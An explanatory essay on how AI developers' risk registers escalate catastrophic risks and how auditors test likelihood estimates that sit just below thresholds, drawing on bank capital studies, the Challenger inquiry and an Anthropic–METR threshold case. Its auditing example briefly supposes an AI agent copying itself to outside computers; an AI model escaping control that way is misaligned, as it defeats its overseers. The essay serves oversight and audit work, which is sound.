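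The categories don't measure severity directly. NVIDIA's examples put molecule discovery in MR3, so a specialised model that designs molecules for healthcare and can't act by itself could avoid approval by a senior manager, even if it might help someone design a chemical weapon. This gap mainly affects narrower models, because any frontier model would be in MR5. NVIDIA also describes its list of examples as incomplete, so its staff may be able to choose a higher category.

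### Few developers set a numerical limit

Severity-first rules determine who makes a decision, but that person also needs to know how much risk the company will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the 12 developers it examined stated a risk tolerance that combined probability and severity. The highest score on that criterion was 10%.

Some developers quantified the harm. xAI's framework gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither framework specified an acceptable probability for these outcomes. Google DeepMind's framework explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment.

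The study examined published commitments, so it may have missed companies' internal limits. Some of the frameworks have also changed since then. For example, the study assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. But Meta's current framework still describes the harm from cyberattacks in words such as "large-scale casualties" and "significant financial loss".

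Without a written limit, a committee that receives a catastrophic entry can call almost any likelihood tolerable. A written limit also makes it easier for outsiders to notice if a company later relaxes its standards.

### A sample rule

The second company could replace its rule about scores of 15 or more with the following one, which borrows from these precedents. Staff go through the steps in order.

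| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is the worst credible outcome in severity class 5, or in class 4 with an irreversibility rating of 3 or 4? | Go to step 2 | The owner keeps the entry, unless its expected loss is over $100 million a year, in which case the risk committee decides |
| 2. Plausibility | Can the staff write down a path from the company's models to the harm, with no step that every reviewer considers impossible? | Go to step 3 | The entry goes on a watch list for up to 12 months |
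| 3. Evidence | Has an independent reviewer confirmed in the past 12 months that the company's models can't substantially contribute to the harm? | The owner keeps the entry until the confirmation expires | The risk committee decides |

The risk committee consists of board members and at least one outside expert, none of whom manages a product. It can accept the risk for up to 12 months, require more controls or tests, or block a release. If it hasn't decided by the planned release date, the release is delayed until it does.

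The company's four entries produce these results:

| Entry | Severity | Irreversibility | Decision-maker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong answers to customers | 3 | 1 | Owner | Expected loss is $1.8 million a year |
| B. Data leak through an agent | 3 | 2 | Owner | Expected loss is $10 million a year |
| C. Stolen weights | 4 | 3 | Risk committee | Many deaths are possible, and no reviewer has ruled out a substantial contribution |
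| D. Decisive help with a biological attack | 5 | 3 | Risk committee | The harm is in the top class, and no reviewer has ruled out a substantial contribution |

Under the old rule, the board discussed A while the owner of D only had to monitor it. Now the committee discusses C and D. It should then look at the likelihood estimates, their ranges and the evidence for them. It might accept C for a year because hired testers repeatedly failed to reach the weights, but require a new study of D because the 0.1% is a guess.

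D's owner would need strong evidence about the model to take D back from the committee. Outside biologists could gather it by turning off the filters, trying hard to draw out the model's abilities, and comparing people who use the model with people who have only other tools. If the model makes no substantial difference, the path to the harm is broken. A lower likelihood estimate alone wouldn't be enough, because no company has a long enough incident record to confirm it.

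Good security wouldn't be enough to take C back either, because a thief who succeeded could still do the same damage. An owner whose controls work well still benefits, because good test results make the committee more likely to accept the risk. The committee can also renew its decision quickly if nothing has changed.

Every decision expires after 12 months, or earlier if the company develops a more capable model, changes a relevant control, or learns of an incident that contradicts its assumptions. The entry then returns to the committee automatically, so nobody has to notice that an old decision is out of date. The European code similarly requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and to reassess their whole framework at least once a year after releasing a model.

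### Too many escalations

If 30 of a register's 100 entries could be catastrophic, a committee that spends an hour on each of those 30 needs almost a full working week. Its members may start approving entries without reading them properly, and the rule would then achieve very little.

The company can reduce the committee's workload by setting the severity threshold high enough. The military's definition of "catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill one person, so using it would escalate far too many of an AI developer's entries. The committee can also review related entries together. Ten scenarios that all start with stolen weights depend on mostly the same controls, so the committee can examine those controls once. It should still keep the entries separate in the register, because the harm and the response may differ.

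Some overload for reviewers is worth accepting. If 30 entries describe risks that really could kill thousands of people, the company needs more reviewers, and raising the severity threshold for escalation would only hide the shortage.

### Far-fetched scenarios

A rule that ignores likelihood could fill the committee's agenda with far-fetched catastrophes. The plausibility step is meant to screen these out. Aviation and AI developers have both faced this problem, but they assign the burden of proof to different sides.

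The FAA normally requires engineers to assume that a single failure will happen. They can leave a failure out only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it wouldn't occur. They can't use probability calculations to make that case, because that would let a manufacturer bring back the numbers that the single-failure rule excludes. Meta's framework instead includes a risk only after someone identifies a causal path to the catastrophe and at least one scenario that the company can simulate.

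Meta's test keeps out more speculation, but it can also exclude a real danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta partly addresses this by listing other possible catastrophes for further research. The sample rule also requires a written path, but staff don't have to be able to simulate it, and reviewers can reject it only if they all agree that some step is impossible. One reviewer can therefore block the rejection of a weak scenario. The company then has to do an extra review, whereas a wrong rejection could leave a catastrophe on the watch list for a year.

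Under this rule, reviewers still judge likelihood roughly when they decide what is plausible. But they only need to separate the possible from the absurd, which is much easier than choosing between 0.1% and 1%.

### Frequent harms

Severity-first rules can also neglect smaller harms that add up. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot causes one death a week. The company values a life at $10 million, so each death is only in severity class 3. But the yearly loss is $520 million, more than five times the expected loss from stolen weights.

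This is why step 1 includes a separate limit on expected loss. The chatbot entry would go to the risk committee because its expected loss is over $100 million a year. Likelihood is a good guide here because weekly deaths soon provide enough data to estimate it reliably. The owners of A and B must still manage their risks, and the company can keep ranking those entries by expected loss.

### Pressure on the severity rating

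If severity alone triggers a review, an owner who wants to avoid review has a reason to understate severity. The owner of C might argue that stolen weights could never cause more than $90 million in damage, which would put the entry in class 3. People can understate likelihood in similar ways, so a severity-first rule may only move the understatement from the likelihood column to the severity column.

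To reach class 3, C's owner would have to cut the severity estimate by a factor of more than 50, and D's owner by a factor of more than 10,000. A reviewer should notice changes that large, but an entry estimated at $110 million would need only a small cut. The rating also depends heavily on which outcomes count as "credible". An owner could lower it by calling a day-long blackout credible and a month-long one far-fetched.

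Someone other than the risk's owner should assign the severity class and record the worst outcome the staff considered, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The class should not assume that the response will succeed. When aircraft engineers count on the crew to limit the effects of a failure, the FAA wants them to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. When rating the theft of model weights, the company should likewise assess the damage from a resulting blackout as if grid operators had no warning.

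## How likelihood estimates come to sit below a threshold

Risk owners have the same reason to understate likelihood as they do to understate severity. Suppose a company's board reviews every catastrophic entry with a likelihood of 1% a year or more. If the register has twenty entries between 0.7% and just under 1% but only two between 1% and 1.3%, it shows bunching, an unexpectedly large number of estimates just below a threshold. Bunching suggests that the threshold influenced the estimates, but not that anyone meant to mislead the board.

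### Intent, motivated reasoning and error

Suppose the best evidence supports a 2% yearly chance that a model's weights are stolen, but the register lists 0.8%. The owner may be deliberately understating the risk, believing the 2% but writing 0.8% to avoid a review. An owner who wants the release to go ahead may also sincerely come to believe 0.8% through motivated reasoning, for example by spending an hour questioning a specialist who estimates 3% but accepting a colleague's 0.8% at once. An owner with no preference could write 0.8% because the list of people with access to the weights was out of date.

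The company needs to know whether a low estimate came from lying, motivated reasoning or an honest mistake, because the remedies differ. The threat of punishment may deter an owner from lying, but it won't correct an estimate the owner believes. Motivated reasoning is a reason to have someone else make the estimate, and an honest mistake calls for better data.

Honest mistakes can collect below the threshold instead of averaging out, even if nobody prefers a low number. A board that reviews only entries at 1% or more will find and correct some of the estimates that are too high, but nobody checks the ones that mistakenly fall below 1%.

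### Seven routes below 1%

Each of these changes brings an entry below a 1% threshold without making the company any safer.

| Route | What the staff do | Figure in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the entry | Divide a 3% chance of theft among four kinds of thief | Four entries at 0.75% |
| Shortening the period | Give a 2% yearly risk as the chance over three months | 0.5% |
| Narrowing the scenario | Keep only the 30% of a 2% risk that involves criminals attacking a power grid | 0.6% |
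| Counting untested controls | Assume that new monitoring stops 80% of a 4% risk | 0.8% |
| Taking the median | Use the middle of five specialists' estimates, whose mean is 3.04% | 0.8% |
| Redefining the classes | Widen the "unlikely" class from under 1% to under 2%, and escalate only entries above it | 1.5%, now "unlikely" |
| Treating missing evidence as safety | Lower a 3% estimate because there has been no theft in five years | 0.5% |

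Splitting an entry or shortening its period can bring an estimate below the threshold without anyone changing their mind about the risk. The four smaller entries still add up to 3% if only one kind of theft can happen in a year. A 2% yearly risk is 9.6% over five years, so the threshold needs a stated period. If the company replaces its model every quarter and each new model brings another 0.5% risk, the company still faces a risk of about 2% over the year, even though three months may seem like the natural period to use.

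Narrowing a scenario is harder to object to, because good practice calls for detailed scenarios. Each added detail makes the estimate easier to discuss but also makes the event less likely. The criminal attack on a power grid may have a likelihood of only 0.6%, but it is a mistake to leave out of the register the scenarios that make up the other 1.4%, such as theft by a government or an attack on hospitals.

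The new monitoring brings the 4% risk below the 1% threshold only if it stops more than three-quarters of thefts. If it stops half of them, the risk is 2%. Until someone tests the monitoring, the entry's place in the register depends on a guess about how many thefts it stops.

Five years without a theft is a poor reason to lower an estimate of the annual likelihood from 3% to 0.5%, because the chance of five years without a theft is 86% if the annual likelihood is 3% and 98% if it is 0.5%.

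People can also combine these methods. Three reductions of 40% each lower an estimate from 4% to 0.86%, and a reviewer who looks at them one at a time might accept all three. Most of the methods also have legitimate uses. For example, a company may reasonably split an entry because different teams manage the controls, as long as it still compares the total with the threshold.

### German banks and their borrowers

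The best measurements of this kind of pressure come from banking. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under international rules known as Basel II, large banks could use their own estimates of the chance of default to calculate how much capital they needed, so a lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Researchers could later compare these estimates with how many borrowers defaulted.

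*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 45 German banks that adopted this approach, using loan records from 2008 to 2012. The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each set of risk models. During the transition, the banks had to estimate default probabilities for all these loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans already under the new rules. Firms often had a loan under the new rules from one bank and a loan not yet under them from another.

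For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower on loans where they set the bank's capital requirement. A reduction of that size would bring an estimate of 1.25% below a 1% threshold, but would leave one of 1.5% above it. The loans with the lower estimates were no safer. Their average predicted default rate was 1.8%, while the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% in every year of the study. For the loans still under the old rules, the predictions were about right or slightly too high.

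The gap was largest among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Part of this gap would appear even with honest estimates, because sorting loans by estimate puts loans whose estimates are too low by chance into the lowest group. Chance can't explain why the average estimate across all the loans was also too low, or why the estimates for the same firm differed.

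Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Under the rules, a small reduction in an estimate was especially valuable to the banks when the estimate was already low, and the low estimates were also the furthest below actual default rates.

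### Whether the German banks knew

Behn and colleagues infer from interest rates that the banks knew about the extra risk in the loans with lower default estimates. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained for loans to the same firm. But the researchers had to work out the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank's loan officers could also have charged the right price while its modellers sincerely produced the wrong probability.

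The banks didn't significantly lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. But by 2009, the shortfall in estimates was about 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that loan officers left out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that were hard to verify.

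A less suspicious explanation is the "winner's curse". Suppose five banks honestly put a borrower's chance of default at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.4%. The most optimistic bank can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the customer, and only its 0.6% enters the records. The average recorded estimate would be too low even though no bank had deliberately lowered its own. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but the higher interest rates suggest it isn't the whole explanation, because a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them less.

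Behn and colleagues also consider whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting their models. If so, the mismatch between capital requirements and losses should have been less severe under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs, but it was worse. They describe the pattern as banks "optimising" their requirements and say their paper is not about outright fraud.

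### Different banks, the same loan

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median reported estimate.

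On average, the lowest bank's estimate was 25% below the median and the highest was 69% above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk reported lower probabilities. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate tended to be about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical 0.7%. The link was stronger for large loans and for private companies, where banks have more room for judgement because less public information exists.

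Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself at different times, so a permanent difference between banks, such as a more relaxed attitude to risk, would not explain it. The link also held among banks that had just arranged a loan and were therefore expected to keep a share of it. This makes it less likely that banks with little capital gave low estimates because they lent only to borrowers they had reason to trust. Poor skill is a weaker explanation, since it should make estimates too high as well as too low.

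The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. Only eight banks made enough loans for that test. The study compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet set their capital requirements. The later journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same main conclusion.

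Disagreement alone is poor evidence of bias, so an auditor who treated every low estimate as suspicious would accuse many honest people. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences between nine American banks' default estimates for shared loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low.

### Trading losses and a real threshold

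Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading shares, currencies and other assets. Their "value at risk" is usually the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators use it to set capital requirements. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's figure is accurate, its losses should exceed it about 0.63 times per quarter. Taking bigger risks should raise the figure but not the number of times losses exceed it.

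Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations. The banks averaged 0.54 excess losses per quarter, close to the expected number. But when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more excess losses in that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this would mean the bank had understated its risk by about 20%.

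The 2008 financial crisis makes this harder to interpret. Excess losses averaged 0.09 per quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. A bank that the crisis caught unprepared could have lost capital and had its risk model fail at the same time, without trying to hide anything. Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

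Begley and colleagues therefore turned to a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more excess losses in a year faces extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. Banks with at most three in the past nine months could expect to stay below the threshold, and they averaged 0.28 excess losses in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight could expect to cross it or had already done so, and they averaged 2.38. Begley and colleagues argue that the second group had less left to lose by understating risk. However, that group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent excess losses may just have a bad model. They also compared only banks with two to seven excess losses, which should have more similar models. Those with two or three averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, and those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

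This threshold applies to a count of actual losses, so a bank that wants to stay below it has an incentive to report more risk. If a threshold applies to the estimate itself, the incentive is to report less. Most thresholds in an AI developer's register would be of the second kind, because the losses they concern have not happened.

A bank can also lower its reported risk through choices that look technical. In data on banks' trading models, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the assumed holding period and the length of the price history. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Someone who reads only the reported figure can't see that the bank could have chosen differently.

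### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

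The estimates of mission failure caused by the main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's, so the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers. The person with the least at stake gave the highest figure. Four estimates are too few to prove that incentives caused the differences, but their order is what one would expect if incentives did.

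Feynman's account illustrates several of the ways a likelihood estimate can come to sit below a threshold. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and because those flights had returned safely, officials took this as evidence that the next one would too. On one flight the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so the damage showed that something was wrong. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so there was no basis for saying it would stop at a third.

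NASA also changed what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, and tests had found many cracks. NASA began to count only complete breaks, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepts that this might have been safe, because inspectors could replace cracked blades before they broke, but he doubts that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough for that.

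Feynman doesn't settle whether the exaggeration was deliberate. He writes that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for its own use or for outsiders, and also that officials "fooled themselves". A manager who repeats a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 for years to reassure Congress may eventually come to believe it.

Investigators looking back at a disaster tend to find warnings that were less clear at the time, but the Shuttle's full record still supports the engineers. It flew 135 missions and lost the vehicle and crew on two of them. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

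### How far this applies to AI developers

AI developers have similar incentives. A high estimate can delay a release, and the company that profits from the release usually makes the estimate. The bank studies suggest that such incentives can distort figures even when supervisors have approved the models behind them.

Developers also have much more room for judgement than the banks did. German banks had years of default records, so a figure far from the truth would eventually have stood out. By contrast, five specialists' estimates of the risk of stolen weights ranged from 0.1% to 12%. One of them estimated 0.8%, so an owner who prefers that figure doesn't have to invent it.

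Competition could also produce a winner's curse. If five developers honestly estimate the risk of releasing similar models and each has a 1% limit, only those with estimates below the limit will release. The estimates for released models would then be too low on average, even if the average of all five was accurate.

Other incentives push estimates up. A safety team may get a larger budget if its risks look serious, and a risk owner may fear the blame if a "negligible" risk comes true. The company also has a reason to avoid underestimates because a catastrophe could destroy it, whereas a bank that underestimates the risk of one loan loses only that loan. These pressures could partly offset the effect of wanting to release, so the 22% to 29% found in Germany is not a forecast for AI.

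Nobody can yet measure the net effect. Behn and colleagues had about 238,000 observations of loans under the new rules and thousands of defaults to compare with the estimates. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, and a few years without one would fit an estimate of 0.8% almost as well as one of 2%. Plosser and Santos could also compare different lenders' estimates for the same loan, which outsiders can't easily do for AI risks because developers assess different models against different definitions.

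None of the AI developers' frameworks, risk reports or outside reviews cited above documents a deliberate understatement of likelihood in a risk register. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's evidence don't establish intent. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of honesty, because the registers are private. Even a leaked register with many entries at 0.8% wouldn't prove intent. An investigator would need further evidence, such as an earlier draft with a higher figure and a message asking for a lower one.

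## How auditors test likelihood estimates

Nobody can observe whether the yearly chance that someone steals the model weights is 0.8% or 2%, so auditors check how the staff produced the figure and whether other evidence fits it. At the first invented company, the board reviews a catastrophic entry only if its likelihood is at least 1% a year, and the entry for stolen weights is just below that, at 0.8%.

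Because no single test can prove that the threshold influenced an estimate, an auditor runs several, starting with those that need only paperwork. The auditor uses the results to decide which entries to re-estimate and whom to interview.

| Test | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Recalculate each figure | Worksheets, the sources they cite, the scoring rules |
| Merge related entries over one period | The full register, with the period and controls for each entry |
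| Read the change history | Dated versions, the reason for each change, release dates |
| Find the smallest change that crosses the threshold | Worksheets, test results for each control |
| Look for bunching | All estimates near the threshold, including deleted entries |
| Re-estimate blind | The scenario and evidence, without the old figure or the threshold |
| Compare estimates with outcomes | Old estimates, logs of incidents and near misses |
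| Compare the register with other documents | Private and public risk reports, board papers, budgets, legal filings |
| Interview dissenters | Each person's estimate from before the group agreed on a figure |

The auditor should collect the original files before telling anyone which entries look odd. Otherwise the risk owners could tidy the records first, even with good intentions.

### Checking the arithmetic

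Suppose the 0.8% comes from a worksheet. The staff started with a 12% chance before controls and assumed that security keys stop 60% of thefts, data caps stop 70% of the rest, and two-person approvals stop 45% of what remains. The auditor repeats the calculation, 12% × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.55, and gets 0.79%, so the multiplication is right.

Auditors next trace each input to its source. If the supplier says its data caps stop only 60% of thefts, the result is 1.06% and the entry should go to the board. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is a copying mistake. METR (2026) found a similar error in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

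An auditor can learn little about motive from one mistake. If the auditor finds eight and all of them lower the likelihood, chance is a poor explanation, because eight independent mistakes that were equally likely to raise or lower it would all lower it only once in 256 times. Even then, the owners may not have intended the bias, since they may have noticed and fixed only the mistakes that made their risks look worse.

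### Merging entries and using one period

Three other entries describe an AI agent copying itself to outside computers. Their likelihoods are 0.6% a year during testing, 0.2% a quarter through a customer's system, and 1.5% over three years through a supplier. Converted to one year, these are about 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.5%. Each is below 1%, but they add up to about 1.9%.

That total is too high if the entries overlap. For example, an agent that escapes during a test on a supplier's servers could fall under two of them. If the second entry already covers every case in the other two, the combined chance is only 0.8%. The auditor has a finding if the total is still above 1% without the overlap. The split may have an innocent reason, such as three teams managing three sets of controls.

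Merging can also go too far, since 200 unrelated entries at 0.01% each add up to 2%. A reasonable rule is to merge entries only if they lead to the same harm and a single control or decision would affect all of them.

### Reading the change history

An estimate of 0.8% deserves a closer look if it was 2% until nine days before a release. The auditor lists every change that moved a catastrophic entry across 1%, in either direction, and compares the dates with the release dates. Suppose ten entries dropped below 1% in a year with three releases, eight of them in the four weeks before a release. Those three four-week periods make up less than a quarter of the year, so they would contain only two or three of the drops if the timing were unrelated to releases.

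Companies also switch on new controls and review their registers at releases, which could explain all eight decreases. The auditor therefore checks whether each control was running on the day the estimate fell. "Monitoring went live on 3 May" is a good reason if the server logs confirm it, but "reassessed" doesn't explain why the estimate changed. The auditor also looks for increases, because staff who really reviewed everything before each release should have raised some estimates as well.

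Changes to a threshold matter as much as changes to the estimates. The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. An auditor would assess the same model under both versions, even if the new wording describes the danger better, so that readers can see whether a different result comes from the model or the wording.

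### How small a change would cross the line

If all the inputs in the worksheet match their sources, the auditor changes them one at a time until the result reaches 1%.

| Input | Staff's figure | Figure at which the entry reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before controls | 12% | 15.2% |
| Thefts stopped by security keys | 60% | 49.5% |
| Thefts stopped by data caps | 70% | 62% |
| Thefts stopped by approvals | 45% | 31% |

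The company would need more than a hundred independent trial attacks to tell 70% from 62% with reasonable confidence, and nobody has carried out any, so the evidence can't show whether the entry is above or below the threshold.

Some honest estimates will always fall near a threshold, so this isn't a sign of bias, but an estimate this close is a poor basis for keeping the entry away from the board. The worksheet's estimate also relies on the controls failing independently. If one administrator can switch off both the data caps and the approvals, the likelihood could exceed the threshold without any of these figures changing.

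### The bunching test

A cluster of estimates just below a threshold may be suspicious, though a single one is not. The auditor chooses a band around the threshold before looking at the estimates, because adjusting the band afterwards makes it easy to find a suspicious pattern. For example, in a band from 0.5% to 1.5%, 11 of the 12 catastrophic entries might fall below the 1% threshold.

If each of the 12 entries were equally likely to fall on either side of the line, there would be 4,096 equally likely patterns. Exactly one entry is above the line in 12 of these patterns, and no entry is above it in one. The chance of a result at least this lopsided would therefore be 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. This figure assumes that entries are equally likely to fall on either side, so it isn't the chance that the owners are honest.

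The assumption that honest estimates fall evenly on both sides of the line often fails for rare risks. Their likelihoods tend to spread over factors of ten, with roughly as many entries between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. In a band from 0.5% to 1.5%, the likelihood doubles between the bottom and the 1% line but grows by only half between the line and the top. About 63% of honest estimates in the band would then fall below the line, and the chance that 11 or more out of 12 do so rises to 3.2%. A band from 0.5% to 2% would correct for this, but many registers also contain more entries at lower likelihoods. If 80% of honest estimates would fall below the line, the chance of 11 or more out of 12 is 27%.

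Bunching can also come from real safety work, which is the intended effect of a threshold. If a company adds controls to its 4% risks until they fall below 1%, then spends its money elsewhere, it will end up with many risks just below 1%. The auditor can check whether this happened by asking for tests of those controls.

A comparison group helps more than a more sophisticated formula. At this company, entries in severity class 4 score 8 just below the 1% line and 12 just above it. Entries with either score require an action plan but don't go to the board, so their owners gain nothing by keeping estimates below 1%. If these entries also cluster below 1%, the board threshold probably isn't the cause.

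The test is weak for small registers. Suppose owners move half of the estimates that belong above the threshold to just below it, so that three-quarters end up below instead of half. With 12 entries near the threshold, an auditor who wants less than a 5% chance of a false alarm needs to see at least 10 below, so the test would catch the problem only 39% of the time. With 50 entries it would catch the problem about 97% of the time, but few registers have 50 catastrophic entries near one threshold. The entries must also be independent. If eight of them rely on the same guess about the monitoring system, they are closer to one piece of evidence than eight.

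### Asking people who don't know the threshold

In a blind re-estimation, the auditor gives specialists the scenario and the evidence but withholds the old estimate, the threshold and the release date. Each specialist works alone. Most of the company's staff will know the 1% rule, so at least some specialists have to come from outside the company.

Suppose the outsiders' average estimate for stolen weights is 1.8%, more than twice the register's figure. They may know less about the controls than the owner, or they may worry more about AI in general. To separate these explanations from any effect of the threshold on the register's figure, the auditor includes some entries far below the threshold. If the register lists those at 0.1% and the outsiders say 0.2%, the outsiders are probably just more pessimistic. If they say 0.11%, the large gap near the threshold needs another explanation.

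In a stronger version, auditors tell a randomly chosen half of the specialists about the threshold. A lower average in that half would show directly that knowing the threshold lowers estimates. The difference would probably understate the effect on owners, because the specialists have no release at stake. The experiment also needs a fairly large group, because estimates of catastrophic risks vary widely between people.

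### Comparing old estimates with what happened

Twelve entries at 0.8% a year should produce about one catastrophe per decade, so a few years without one don't show that the estimates are right. The auditor can check earlier steps in a scenario instead. Suppose the staff assumed two stolen engineer logins a year, and the security log lists seven in one year. If the true average were two, seven or more would occur in fewer than one year in 200. With everything else unchanged, the theft estimate should rise in proportion, from 0.8% to 2.8%. But the log may be longer because the company installed better detection. In that case, the old figure was too low because some stolen logins went undetected, and part of the increase isn't new.

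Auditors can also check an owner's past estimates of ordinary risks, because the same people often estimate catastrophic ones. If an owner gave ten events a 10% chance each and four of them happened, that owner probably tends to guess low. A good record on ordinary risks is less reassuring, since the owner had no reason to guess low to keep those risks away from the board.

To make these comparisons, an auditor needs to know what a log covers. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for break-ins and found three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, then asked which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that these were the only incidents. An auditor needs the same answers before treating a small number of incidents as evidence of safety.

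### METR and the factor of two

The best public example of a figure near a threshold concerns the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it if its overall progress in AI capabilities is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

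This threshold is for a rate, not a likelihood, but an auditor faces the same problem with both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's later statements.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
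| August | Private version | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | It is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
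| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress |

According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A result of 1.97 is 1.5% short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's later benchmark analysis illustrates the uncertainty. METR combined many test scores into one index and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure was 1.4 when METR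 included models from all developers.

In fairness to Anthropic, its central estimate was below 2, and its staff thought the truth was probably lower still. But the public sentence left out the admission that the company might already be above the threshold, so readers would have come away more confident than the staff who wrote the private version. An auditor could report that omission without knowing why it happened. Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, because Anthropic gave METR both the figures and its own written doubts.

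METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Low risk is compatible with meeting an early-warning threshold, which should be reached before the risk becomes high. Raising the estimate from 1.97 to 2.03 would have changed whether Anthropic had met the threshold, but it would barely have changed the risk.

Anthropic based its November statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. As Zinner points out, the statement can be true even if Mythos 5.2 alone doesn't meet the threshold. But "not yet by a factor of 2" describes the present, while the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. An auditor would therefore ask what Anthropic was forecasting in August. If it already expected a doubling, it should have announced it then, but if its forecasts changed in the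 autumn, the two statements are consistent.

Published estimates rose over that period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the technical report for one Anthropic model in late September, about 1.7 in a later report, and 1.9 once METR added unreleased models. A published figure of "at least 1.5" and a private estimate of almost 2 can both be correct, but they give readers very different impressions.

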